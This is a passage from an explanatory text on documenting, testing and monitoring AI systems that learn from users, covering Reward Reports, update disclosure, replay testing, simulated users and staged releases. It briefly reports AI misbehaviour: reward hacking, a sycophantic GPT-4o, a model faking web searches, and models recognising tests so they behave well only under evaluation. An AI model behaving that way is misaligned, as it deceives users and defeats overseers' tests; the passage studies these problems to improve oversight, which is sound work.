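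*Optimisation intent* covers the system's purpose and horizon, why it needs to learn, what earns reward, which oversight metrics stay outside the reward, and any known reward hacking. "We monitor user wellbeing" is a poor answer because it names no measure, so no evidence could contradict it. For the viewer who falls asleep, a better answer would be the share of minutes that play more than an hour after the viewer last touched the screen. The designers could add that they keep this metric out of the reward because the app might lower it by repeatedly prompting people to tap the screen.

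The *institutional interface* section covers whose job the system takes over, whom else it affects, and how those people can contest what it does. "All users and the general public" is a poor answer because it gives nobody a role. In the traffic control example, two city departments can review and contest the system's performance every six weeks.

*Implementation* is the most technical part. It covers how the designers calculate the reward, what the system observes, how they measure it, and how data from use feeds into retraining. "The reward is engagement" tells a reader almost nothing. The traffic example, an invented deployment that advises self-driving cars near a Californian freeway exit, gives the whole formula:

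$$r(t) = v^* - |v^* - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max\big(h^* - h_i(t),\, 0\big)$$

Here v(t) is the average speed of traffic and v* is the target, 25 metres per second. The gap between car i and the car ahead, in seconds, is h_i(t), and the reward falls when a gap is below h*, which is one second. The weight α is 0.1. The reward falls by 1 point when traffic moves 1 metre per second below the target, and by 0.05 for each car that follows half a second too closely. Bringing traffic 1 metre per second closer to the target therefore offsets the penalty for twenty cars following that closely. A city engineer who saw the formula could object to this trade-off before the system controlled any traffic.

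Companies have reasons not to publish a full Reward Report. A video app that published its exact reward formula, for example, would help creators make videos to exploit it. A company could keep the full report for its own staff and auditors, and publish a shorter one with the purpose, the kinds of signal in the reward, the oversight metrics and the dates of changes. The public would then have to trust that the two versions agree, unless someone independent had read both.

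The evaluation section of a Reward Report covers the tests before release, the standards the system must meet, and what has happened in use. A poor answer lists scores without explaining what they fail to cover. Gilbert and colleagues also ask whether the system has behaved unexpectedly since release, which is harder to answer with a score.

The last part, *system maintenance*, covers how often the authors will revisit the report, which update triggers will prompt them to do so sooner, and the changelog. A promise to update the report "as needed" is too vague to commit anyone to anything. Triggers don't have to be numerical; those in the traffic example include a new local law, an unfamiliar kind of vehicle at the exit, and heavy staff turnover in the city departments that oversee the system. Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from other documentation, because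 each entry revises the assumptions in earlier reports.

### What BlenderBot 3's report could not answer

Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, using public material and correspondence with its designers. The evaluation is the most useful part. Before release, 46% of paid testers rated the chatbot knowledgeable, compared with 23% for the previous version, but their conversations lasted only 15 messages. After release, users gave a thumbs-up to about 4% of the largest model's replies and marked about 1% as off topic. Most replies got no rating. Users may react only to the very best and worst replies, so the ratings Meta planned to use for retraining could have made the chatbot seem much more helpful than it was.

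The report is much weaker on what Meta wanted the chatbot to do. It lists three possible goals: keeping up a conversation, learning from feedback, or some mixture of the two within safety limits. Meta could have prioritised any of them after release. Yet the entry on the reward describes it as minimising safety risk, which must be incomplete for a chatbot meant to be engaging. The entries on measurement and engineering tricks are blank.

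Meta had not disclosed how often it would retrain the model or specified any event that would prompt a new report. Gilbert and colleagues guessed that a scandal might prompt one, like the scandal over Tay, an earlier chatbot that users tricked into repeating offensive remarks. In January 2023, five months after launch, there were no updates to record in the changelog.

Lambert argues that the burden of documentation falls on the public because the companies building these systems face little regulation. The BlenderBot report shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in published tests but cannot decide when another organisation will retrain its product. They also cannot tell whether a blank entry means that Meta had no plan or kept its plan private.

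### A film website and a freeway exit

The report on MovieLens covers real events over a much longer period. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have run this film recommendation site since 1997, and Gilbert and colleagues reconstructed its history up to 2015. Until 2014 the site ordered films by the rating it predicted a user would give. It then began to use

$$0.9 \times \text{rank of predicted rating} + 0.1 \times \text{rank of recent popularity}$$

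where each rank runs from 0 to 1 and popularity is the number of ratings in the past ten days. A film with ranks of 0.95 for rating and 0.2 for popularity scores 0.875. One with 0.9 for both scores 0.9 and now comes first, although the user would probably like it slightly less.

A history of changes to MovieLens would help anyone who uses the site's data. In 2003 MovieLens introduced half-star ratings and began requiring new users to rate 15 films before they got recommendations. About one in eight never finished, so the ratings from those years include few from people who gave up. The site also records when someone rates a film, not when they watch it, which makes it hard to detect the effects of its recommendations.

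The changelog entry for the 2014 version mentions a new star graphic and film posters but omits the most important change, the addition of popularity to the reward. That change appears only in other parts of the report, so a reader who relied on the changelog would miss it.

The traffic report has an invented changelog that records changes and the reasons for them. In it, the released system performs worse than the simulation predicted, and engineers decide that the 500-metre simulated road was too short for normal traffic patterns to develop. They lengthen the road to 800 metres and retrain the system.

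Officials take longer to respond to the second problem in that changelog. On 1 April, they report that the system is hindering diesel vehicles and add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics. On 15 May, they note that far fewer diesels are using the exit, but record no action. On 12 June, residents of a nearby town complain about diesels driving through their streets, and the cities call an emergency meeting. A task force is set up there, with about twelve more weeks to recommend a solution.

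The oversight metric worked, but nobody was required to act on it. The agencies had agreed to review any "significant" shift without deciding in advance how large a shift had to be to count. A changelog makes such a delay visible afterwards. To shorten the delay, the report would also need to name someone with the power to pause the system and set a deadline for deciding. One of the two proposed solutions is a local law restricting diesels on residential streets, so the city might end up changing its rules to suit the controller.

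### A short report for the video app

The hypothetical video app could begin with a report that fits on a page.

| Part | Entry at release |
|---|---|
| System details | Version 1.0, released 1 March. The recommendations team runs it and answers questions at a public address. |
| Optimisation intent | Purpose: help people find videos they are glad they watched. Reward: watch-time, with a discount factor of 0.9. Main assumption: people watch longer when they enjoy themselves. |
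| Oversight metric | Share of users who report regret in a weekly survey, 1.0% at release. It stays out of the reward because few people answer, and the app might learn to please them just before the survey. |
| Institutional interface | Viewers can clear their history. Parents can switch off autoplay. Creators can appeal if the app stops showing their videos. |
| Implementation | The app counts every minute that plays, including autoplay, and retrains weekly. |
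| Evaluation | Watch-time rose 3% in a two-week A/B test, with no measurable change in regret. The test could not detect slower effects. |
| System maintenance | Review every three months, or immediately if regret reaches 1.1%. The head of product then has a week to decide whether to pause retraining, and must record the reasons. |

By the end of the summer, the team has had to revise two of its assumptions.

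| | Version 1.1, 10 May | Version 1.2, 9 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for review | Users complain that videos play all night | Regret reaches 1.1% |
| Earlier assumption | If a video is playing, somebody is watching | People watch longer when they enjoy themselves |
| Finding | 6% of minutes play more than an hour after the last touch | One respondent in ten watches past midnight. Regret in this group has risen from 1.9% to 2.9%, while their watch-time has also risen. Everyone else's regret is still 0.9% |
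| Change | Those minutes no longer earn reward | Autoplay stops at midnight, and the team tracks late-night regret separately |
| Prediction | Their share halves within a month | Late-night regret falls below 2.0% within six weeks |

The August entry narrows the main assumption, because more viewing late at night is no longer evidence of enjoyment. The team would also need enough survey answers to know that the rise from 1.0% to 1.1% was not due to chance. If late-night regret stays high, the team will know that autoplay was not the main cause. If the entry described this change only as "improved the late-night experience", the next engineer would have nothing to check.

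*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) offers six questions for describing a change to a model: what changes, why, what data it needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects and what type of model it is. These would make the May entry more precise. They would help less in August, because the taxonomy leaves out controls around a model and has no question about which assumption turned out to be wrong.

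### Keeping up with several updates a day

If Cursor spent half an hour writing a changelog entry for each of its roughly 33 weekly versions, the work would take more than 16 hours a week. Much of it would also go out of date quickly. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that documents written by hand after development soon fall behind the data and the code. It describes DocML, a tool that links documentation to code and prompts developers to fill it in as they work.

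Software can record most of the facts for a Reward Report. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends storing the version of the reward code and the separate parts of the reward with each training example. Engineers can then see which part a model exploited and rescore old examples after changing the code. When another model does the scoring, its prompts, grading rules and thresholds are also part of the reward, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to document them and track their versions.

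People then need to write only when they change the reward, an assumption, an oversight metric or a trigger. A week of 33 checkpoints trained on the same reward could share one written entry, as long as somebody also compares the latest version with the original release to catch gradual decline. Each of Cursor's corrections to Composer's reward would deserve its own entry.

Automation also makes it easier to produce documents for appearance's sake. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about 2 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. An adapted model's card is on average about half as long as the original's, and about 30% of adapted models have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". This does little harm when the text lists file versions, but it is much worse when software makes up the reasons for a decision, because a language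 model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. A reader can learn more from whether earlier predictions ever failed, and how the developer responded, than from the document's length.

### Who uses the format

Companies do not seem to have taken up Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wrote all four examples in the 2023 paper, and one describes an invented deployment. The Reward Reports project, which is behind the format, promised "a rich set" of further examples on *Building Accountable and Transparent RL*, its page for a June 2022 workshop. But the public collection shows little sign of recent maintenance. In January 2026 the project's website was still advertising for interns, and its team page listed Lambert as about to join DeepMind for the summer of 2021. Hugging Face still teaches the format and invites the public to contribute.

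Similar ideas have appeared elsewhere. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a "policy card" that would describe what a policy optimises, where it is valid, what limits it stays within and how it should fail safely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, added seven measures of how they monitor their models after release.

System cards and release notes already do part of what a Reward Report is meant to do. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents of nine AI providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

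| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Public changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way for outsiders to check that the model in use is the one tested | 0 |

Only one author did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. Providers announced new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behave. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", but software developers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest to making that connection, though some of its figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Connecting results to versions seems technically feasible, since the hosting company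 Replicate already labels each version with a fingerprint calculated from its contents.

A perfect score on the survey would still not amount to a Reward Report, because none of its seven groups of questions covers what a model is rewarded for. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o and Cursor's account of Composer, which explain which part of the reward went wrong and how the company responded. These accounts are more informative than most system cards, which *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticises for often being too general to act on. But each company chose what to disclose and when, and neither committed to publishing such accounts regularly.

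### What to tell users about an update

People who use a system often learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Hardly any user of a video app will read its changelog, and a doctor in an emergency department has no time to read one. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) define *update opacity* as users being unable to understand why a system now gives a different output for the same input.

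One example is software that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. Eight months after release, new scanner software alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and the doctors' sense of when to rely on it is out of date.

Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, and telling them nothing would leave these doctors with the wrong expectations. Ferrario and Hatherley propose disclosure whenever

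$$\Delta\big(m(t_0), m(t_i)\big) > \epsilon$$

where m(t) is a list of measurements of the system at time t, t_0 is the original release and t_i is the latest update. Δ is the distance between the two lists, which could simply be the sum of the changes, and ε is a threshold that depends on the setting. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, the share of patients over 75 whom the software would transfer rises from 30% to 42%, and ε is 5 percentage points. The changes add up to 13 points, so the provider has to tell the doctors. If the list contained only accuracy, the total would be 1 point and the doctors would hear nothing. The rule therefore depends on measuring the right groups of people.

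If a provider measures every update against the original release, then once the system has changed enough to trigger one notice, every later update will trigger another, even if it changes almost nothing. The provider could avoid this by measuring against the last version it told users about.

Different people also need different amounts of detail. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest showing doctors a short banner in the software they already use, with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ. One tap would show which recommendations changed and in which direction. The hospital's managers would get a structured summary, and auditors would get the full record of tests and reasons. In the video app, viewers might need only a line explaining that autoplay now stops at midnight, while creators would want to know that minutes played to sleeping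 viewers no longer count.

Changes outside the model can matter to users as much as changes to the model itself. Abraham and Bucknall would require providers to disclose any change to system prompts, filters, tools or the routing between models within a fixed period, but to retest fully only when capabilities or refusals shift substantially. Their rule would cover OpenAI's first attempt to fix GPT-4o, which was a change to its system prompt.

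Suppose that four days after the stroke software's update, a doctor who has not heard about it follows the software's advice and keeps a patient who should have gone to a specialist centre. The provider can show that the software met its standards, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the software arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley want users or their organisations to acknowledge each important notice, so that there is a record of whether the warning arrived. But a doctor in a hurry may dismiss a banner without taking it in, so the hospital would still need to check whether its staff had changed how they used the advice.

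## Testing an update and releasing it in stages

A company has to learn what an update changes before it can tell doctors or viewers. Suppose the video app's engineers have trained a new recommender. They can test it in five stages. The first two expose nobody to the new version, and each later stage exposes more people to it or exposes them for longer.

| Stage | Whose reactions count | What it can detect | What it misses |
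|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Real users, reacting to the old version | Large changes in reward, bad replies to familiar requests | Reactions to anything the old version never did |
| Simulation | Invented users | Broken tools, failures over several turns | Whatever real people do and invented ones don't |
| Small live trial | About 1% of users, for days | Crashes and common harms | Rare harms, small effects |
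| Staged release | 5% to 50% of users, for weeks | Smaller effects, overloaded servers | Slow effects, and effects that reach both groups |
| Lasting holdout group | A few per cent kept on the old version, for months or years | Slow effects on users | Changes that reach the holdout group too, such as what creators make |

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how much reward a new policy would earn, using data that the developer logged under an old one. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to logged sequences that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of sequence i is

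$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where T is the number of steps and π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that a policy takes action a_t in state s_t. The estimate is the average, over all logged sequences, of each sequence's weight times its total reward.

Suppose the old policy showed comedies half the time and documentaries half the time, and the new one would show documentaries 90% of the time. Each logged documentary multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each comedy by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average weight is 1, so the estimate is right on average. But the mean squared weight after one step is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, and it grows by a factor of 1.64 with each further step. Dividing the number of logged sequences by the mean squared weight roughly measures how much information they contain.

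| Steps in each sequence | Mean squared weight | What a million sequences are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 610,000 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 84,000 |
| 10 | 141 | 7,100 |
| 20 | 19,800 | 50 |

With 20 steps, a typical sequence of ten comedies and ten documentaries has a weight of about 0.00004. A run of 20 documentaries, which the old policy produces about once in a million sequences, has a weight of about 127,000. The estimate therefore depends on what a few viewers happened to do.

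*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the data needed can double with every added step, even with a variant that accepts some bias for steadier estimates. Another variant weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, but Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this doesn't always help. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids multiplying weights over many steps by comparing how often each policy reaches each state. The developer then has to estimate those frequencies, which is hard without knowing how users respond.

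Logs are much more useful for evaluating small changes. If the new policy showed documentaries 55% of the time, a million logged 20-step sequences would still be about as informative as 820,000 collected under the new policy. This is a reason to prefer small updates, but a series of them can add up to a large decline that no single comparison reveals.

The method cannot evaluate an action that the old policy never took, because the formula would divide by zero. To use it, developers have to keep some randomness in what the system shows and record the probabilities.

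### Replaying real conversations

A chatbot can give an almost unlimited number of replies, so few of the new model's replies will be in the log. A developer can instead cut off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They predicted how often new models would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then compared the predictions with what happened in use.

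When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replay did less well when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a simple guess that each rate would stay the same.

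The largest error for that model was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can fix.

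Replay also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. A model asked to sort conversations into tests and real use classed at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This helps address the worry that a capable model behaves well only during tests.

Replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. It also needs a lot of data to find rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

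### Simulated users

To see what happens after the first reply, developers often have a language model play the user. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian bank, screens versions of its card-support chatbot this way before customers use them. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. When the chatbot tries to use one of the bank's tools, such as the one that reissues a card, the simulator makes up a plausible result, so the test never affects the real system.

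In one round of testing, the best version passed customers to a human unnecessarily in 16% of simulated conversations, and the two worst did so in 34%. Nubank later screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The chosen model did much worse than the existing one at looking up information, so engineers revised its instructions before a live A/B test. In that test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a human rose by 8.8 percentage points, and their satisfaction did not measurably change.

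The simulated customers were not very realistic. They wrote 50 words or fewer in 22% of conversations, compared with 89% for real customers. The simulator still identified the best and worst of four earlier versions, though a random ranking would do that one time in twelve. The simulator did not test the bank's own systems, including delays and lasting changes to accounts.

If simulated users behave differently from real ones, the test results can be wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 451 people and 31 language models the same 165 customer-service tasks to complete with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, which tended to give all their details at once, stay polite and seldom push back. A company that required a 70% success rate for release could therefore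 approve this agent after testing it with simulated users, even though its success rate with people was below 70%.

Comparing two versions is safer if the simulator inflates both scores equally, but it may not. For example, if simulated users always supply their order number, the scores won't reflect that one version has become better at asking for a missing one.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a product with a good average score can still work badly for them. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users follow their assigned role, and reports that their most common lapse hardly affects the agent's score, so developers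 need to read some of the conversations as well as the results.

### When a policy exploits the simulator

Training against simulated users creates another problem because the policy can learn their quirks. In a *LOGIGEN* (2026) experiment, an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned more reward than one trained with a varied user, but its real ability declined. It could, for example, learn phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulator.

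*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how the choice of simulated user in training affects results with real users. One assistant was trained with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance, although its reward had risen during training. The second won 58.1%.

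Better data doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) built a simulated version of the Chinese shopping site Taobao from hundreds of millions of customer records. They found that a powerful algorithm could do well in the simulated shop and badly in the real one, so they penalised unusual actions. A policy trained in the simulator then raised revenue on the real site by more than 2% compared with a conventional method. The penalty involves the same compromise as importance sampling, because a policy that resembles the old one has more predictable effects but less room to improve.

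### Testing where a learning system is heading

If a system learns separately from each user, it soon exists in thousands of versions, and nobody can retest them all. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how different histories of use could shape the system. Evaluators would run many copies in a *sandbox*, a closed test environment, and give each copy a different long series of sessions. Some copies would receive scripted inputs, some would interact with simulated users who react to what the copy does, and some would face attackers. At regular intervals, the evaluators would pause learning and give every copy the same tests.

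This approach would suit CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant that learns to give in to its users. One copy could spend six simulated months with security researchers and another with impatient developers. Asking both copies about malware every week would show which group of users weakened CodeBot's refusals, and how quickly.

Evaluators could also use these records to train a model that predicts the system's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs, with an estimate of uncertainty. If the model predicted bad behaviour, the developer could pause learning before any harm occurred.

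Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge two obstacles. One is that the system might be chaotic, so that tiny differences between two histories grow exponentially. If the forecasting error doubles with every session, an initial error of 0.1% passes 50% after nine sessions, and measuring the starting point ten times more precisely delays this by only three or four sessions.

The system might also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and seldom leaves. If one history in a thousand leads to a dangerous pattern, 500 sandbox runs have a 61% chance of missing it. An attacker could then search for that history deliberately. No number of good runs can prove that no such pattern exists.

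Developers could reduce both risks by choosing learning methods that shrink small differences, or by limiting how much a system can learn between checks. Nobody knows yet whether a general-purpose system can learn usefully under such limits. The sandbox would also rely on simulated users, whose errors could build up over months of simulated use. For now, the proposal is most useful for finding bad trajectories, and a clean result offers little reassurance.

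For a single shared model such as Cursor's, which gets a set of coding tests before each release, direct retesting is still practical.

### From one per cent of users to half

A live trial shows how users actually react to a change, so developers don't have to guess. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn, which ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, releases a change to 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users. The early steps limit damage, and the 50% step is used to measure the effect. If a share q of users gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which is smallest when q is one half. At 5%, the margin of error is 2.3 times as wide as at 50%.

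LinkedIn decides whether to expand a trial by estimating the risk of the next step:

$$\text{risk} = |\delta| \times r \times q$$

δ is the relative change in a measure among affected users, and r is the share of users the change can affect. If a new recommender cuts watch time by 2% among the half of users it can affect, the risk is 0.1% at the 10% step and 0.25% at the 25% step. A company that tolerates a risk of up to 0.2% would stop at 10%. LinkedIn also sets minimum values for r and q, so that severe harm to a small group still counts.

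Xu and colleagues replayed the procedure on 484 past experiments. It flagged 29% as too risky before they reached half of users, and 13% only at the 25% step. The rest took a median of 12 days to reach 50%.

The settings favour speed. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of stopping one that is acceptable. If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, the system recommends expanding. This is reasonable for a new font colour, but a trial of a chatbot that people consult in a crisis should stay small while the evidence is unclear. Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026), in *AI Application Operations*, recommend setting the threshold for each step in advance, which at least makes a company choose its default before it becomes impatient to release.

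Small trials also miss rare harms. In an app with 10 million users, a harm that affects one user in a million has about a 10% chance of reaching anyone in a trial on 1% of users, but would affect about ten people after full release. A trial can also only detect what it measures, as OpenAI learned when a flattering version of GPT-4o did well in an A/B test based on users' approval.

Frequent retraining makes staged release harder. Cursor's five-hour training cycle could run 57 times in twelve days, so the version that reaches half of users would not be the one that started at 1%. A company can freeze the new version during the trial. It can also test the training procedure in stages, keeping the reward fixed and running quick tests on each checkpoint, but the result would then apply to the procedure, with no guarantee of how the next checkpoint will behave.

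### Effects that take longer than the test

Most A/B tests last a few weeks, but people's reactions can keep changing for much longer. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) discusses two common reasons. A *novelty effect* fades as people get used to something new, and a *primacy effect* grows as they learn to use it.

Meta tested sending some Facebook users only a few notifications (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023). Their usage was lower at first but slowly recovered, and after a year they used Facebook more than the others. A two-week test would have favoured sending more notifications.

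The music service Pandora ran one of the largest long tests. It divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups and played each group a different amount of advertising for 21 months (Goli, Huang and colleagues, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). The group with the most adverts heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. According to an abstract of the study from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019), listeners were three times as sensitive to advertising as a one-month test would have suggested, so if the short test had shown a 1% loss of listening, the company should have expected 3%.

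How long a test should run depends on what it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle but the effect on subscriptions took less than six months.

A test can also mislead if it counts only the users who stay. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) discusses this problem. Suppose 1,000 users of the old version of a video app each watch 10 videos a week. With the new version, 120 of them leave and the other 880 watch 11 each. Viewing per active user has risen by 10%, but total viewing has fallen from 10,000 videos a week to 9,680.

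A long-term *holdout group*, whose members stay on an older or simpler version, can reveal such effects. Facebook kept a random group of users free of news-feed adverts for years, and the study registered in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) used this group to compare how much people with and without adverts valued the site.

During a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss any improvements. Xu and colleagues complain that most long holdouts at LinkedIn taught nobody anything, and recommend them only where people are likely to respond differently over time. Most systems that learn from their users meet that condition. The old version must also stay frozen or train only on its own users' data. Otherwise the holdout group gradually gets the update it was supposed to avoid.

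### When one group affects the other

A/B tests assume that what happens in one group does not affect the other. This assumption fails when the two recommenders being compared train on the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment in which a platform recommended newer posts to some users. Users whose algorithm had not changed also began to read newer posts, because their algorithm was learning from the first group's clicks. The platform had assigned whole countries to each version, so influence between friends was unlikely to explain much of this effect.

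The bias can reverse the result of a test. Suppose people watch cookery videos for 3 minutes on average and travel videos for 5. Version A always shows whichever kind has done better so far, and a few unlucky early results have left it showing only cookery. Version B shows a randomly chosen kind 10% of the time and the better kind otherwise.

| | Average minutes with separate data | Average minutes with shared data |
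|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Version B | 4.9 | 4.9 |

When the two versions share data, A learns from B's exploration that travel videos are better, and wins the test without exploring itself. If the company then releases A to everyone, the exploration stops, and A can get stuck again on the next unfamiliar kind of video. Li and colleagues prove that sharing data can reverse the ranking when the worse version explores too little, but in the models they study, the ranking stays correct when that version explores too much.

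A staged release is a way to check an A/B test. Overall results should improve as more users move to the version that seemed better in the test. If they get worse, the test was probably wrong.

Each remedy has a drawback. A company can train each version only on its own users' data, but in a 1% trial the new version would then learn from 1% of the usual data and might look worse than it is. The company can instead switch all users back and forth between the versions, but then a purchase this week may be due to a recommendation the other version made last week. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared pool of data but weighting each example by how likely it is to have come from each version. This works if the company can estimate those weights accurately.

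Companies can also randomise whole regions, or clusters of people who mostly interact with one another. This also keeps effects that spread between friends within the same group, but it greatly reduces precision. Suppose a million users live in 50 regions of 20,000, and differences between regions account for 1% of the variation in watch-time. The standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of users by 1 + 19,999 × 0.01, or about 201, so the million users provide about as much information as 5,000 assigned individually.

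The recommender's effect on what creators produce is even harder to test because, as in the trials of social media feeds, both groups see the same creators' work. The app could give the new recommender to everyone in one country whose creators and viewers share a language that few others speak. It could then track for several months whether new videos there become angrier or more repetitive than those elsewhere. But few countries are suitable, and an election in one could spoil the comparison.

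### When experiments need consent or review

Pandora assigned nearly 35 million of its 80 million active users to hear different amounts of advertising, as Quartz reported in *Pandora tested listeners tolerance for advertisements by experimenting on 35 million users*. People often defend such tests by arguing that a company could make the same change for everybody without asking, whereas a test exposes fewer people and shows whether the change is harmful. This argument is good when the company does not know which version is better and would be willing to release either.

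The argument is weaker when the company expects one group to be worse off. Xu and colleagues mention experiments that deliberately slow a website down to learn how users react. These are acceptable because a slow page does little harm and the results are useful. But it would be indefensible to give people a chatbot that staff suspect of encouraging delusions in order to measure how many become deluded.

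In the United States, the federal rules on research with human subjects apply mainly to federally funded research, so a company can often test its own product without asking an ethics board. The safeguards for an experiment should depend on how much harm it could do and whether people would notice the harm in time to leave. A general notice is enough for a new layout or a modest change in advertising. Independent review is appropriate when an experiment could cause serious or lasting harm, tries to change people's moods or political views, or is likely to include children or people in crisis. The highest-risk experiments should include only people who have specifically agreed to take part.

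Consent can make an experiment less informative. Volunteers differ from other users, and people who know that a chatbot may flatter them will look out for flattery. A review board could let the company withhold that detail if the risk is low, people can leave at any time and the company explains the experiment afterwards. Someone outside the product team should also be able to stop the experiment, especially in a holdout that lasts for years, because evidence of harm to one group may emerge partway through.

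Using old logs raises a milder version of the problem. Williams and colleagues replayed only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats. This respects users' choices, but the predictions may be less accurate for people who opted out, perhaps because they discuss more private matters.

Individual consent is impossible when an experiment covers a whole city. If a fleet operator tries a new driving policy on all its cars in a city, pedestrians take part whether or not they agree to. The city government should decide whether the trial goes ahead, and agree with the operator beforehand on an end date and on the number of injuries that would end it sooner.

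## Monitoring the system in use and responding to harm

The last stage of a release gives all users the same version, but a system that keeps learning soon differs from that version. The team that runs it has to decide what to measure, how large a change is worth acting on, and who will act.

### Four things to watch

For the video app, the team could watch the following.

| What to watch | Measure | Source of the data | Typical delay |
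|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of viewing by children | The app's logs | Minutes to a day |
| The policy's behaviour | How often each version shows violent videos to 1,000 fixed test profiles | Automatic tests | Under an hour per version |
| Effects on users | Regret among users of the current version, compared with a holdout group | Surveys | Weeks to months |
| Effects on people who do not use the app | Complaints from people whom creators filmed in pranks | A public complaint form, police records | Months |

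The measures that are quickest to collect are the least direct evidence of harm. An operator can see from the logs within a day that children are watching more, but the cause may only be a school holiday. Reports of regret are more direct evidence, but they take weeks to collect.

The app may start showing more violence for reasons unrelated to its policy, such as a war in the news. The team can rule these out by testing every version on the same 1,000 invented viewing histories and the same pool of videos.

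The last row is the easiest to neglect because people who have never opened the app do not appear in its logs. A holdout group cannot reveal effects on them either, since creators film passers-by regardless of which version a given viewer has. To learn about these effects, the company has to give these people a way to complain or get records from someone who already hears from them.

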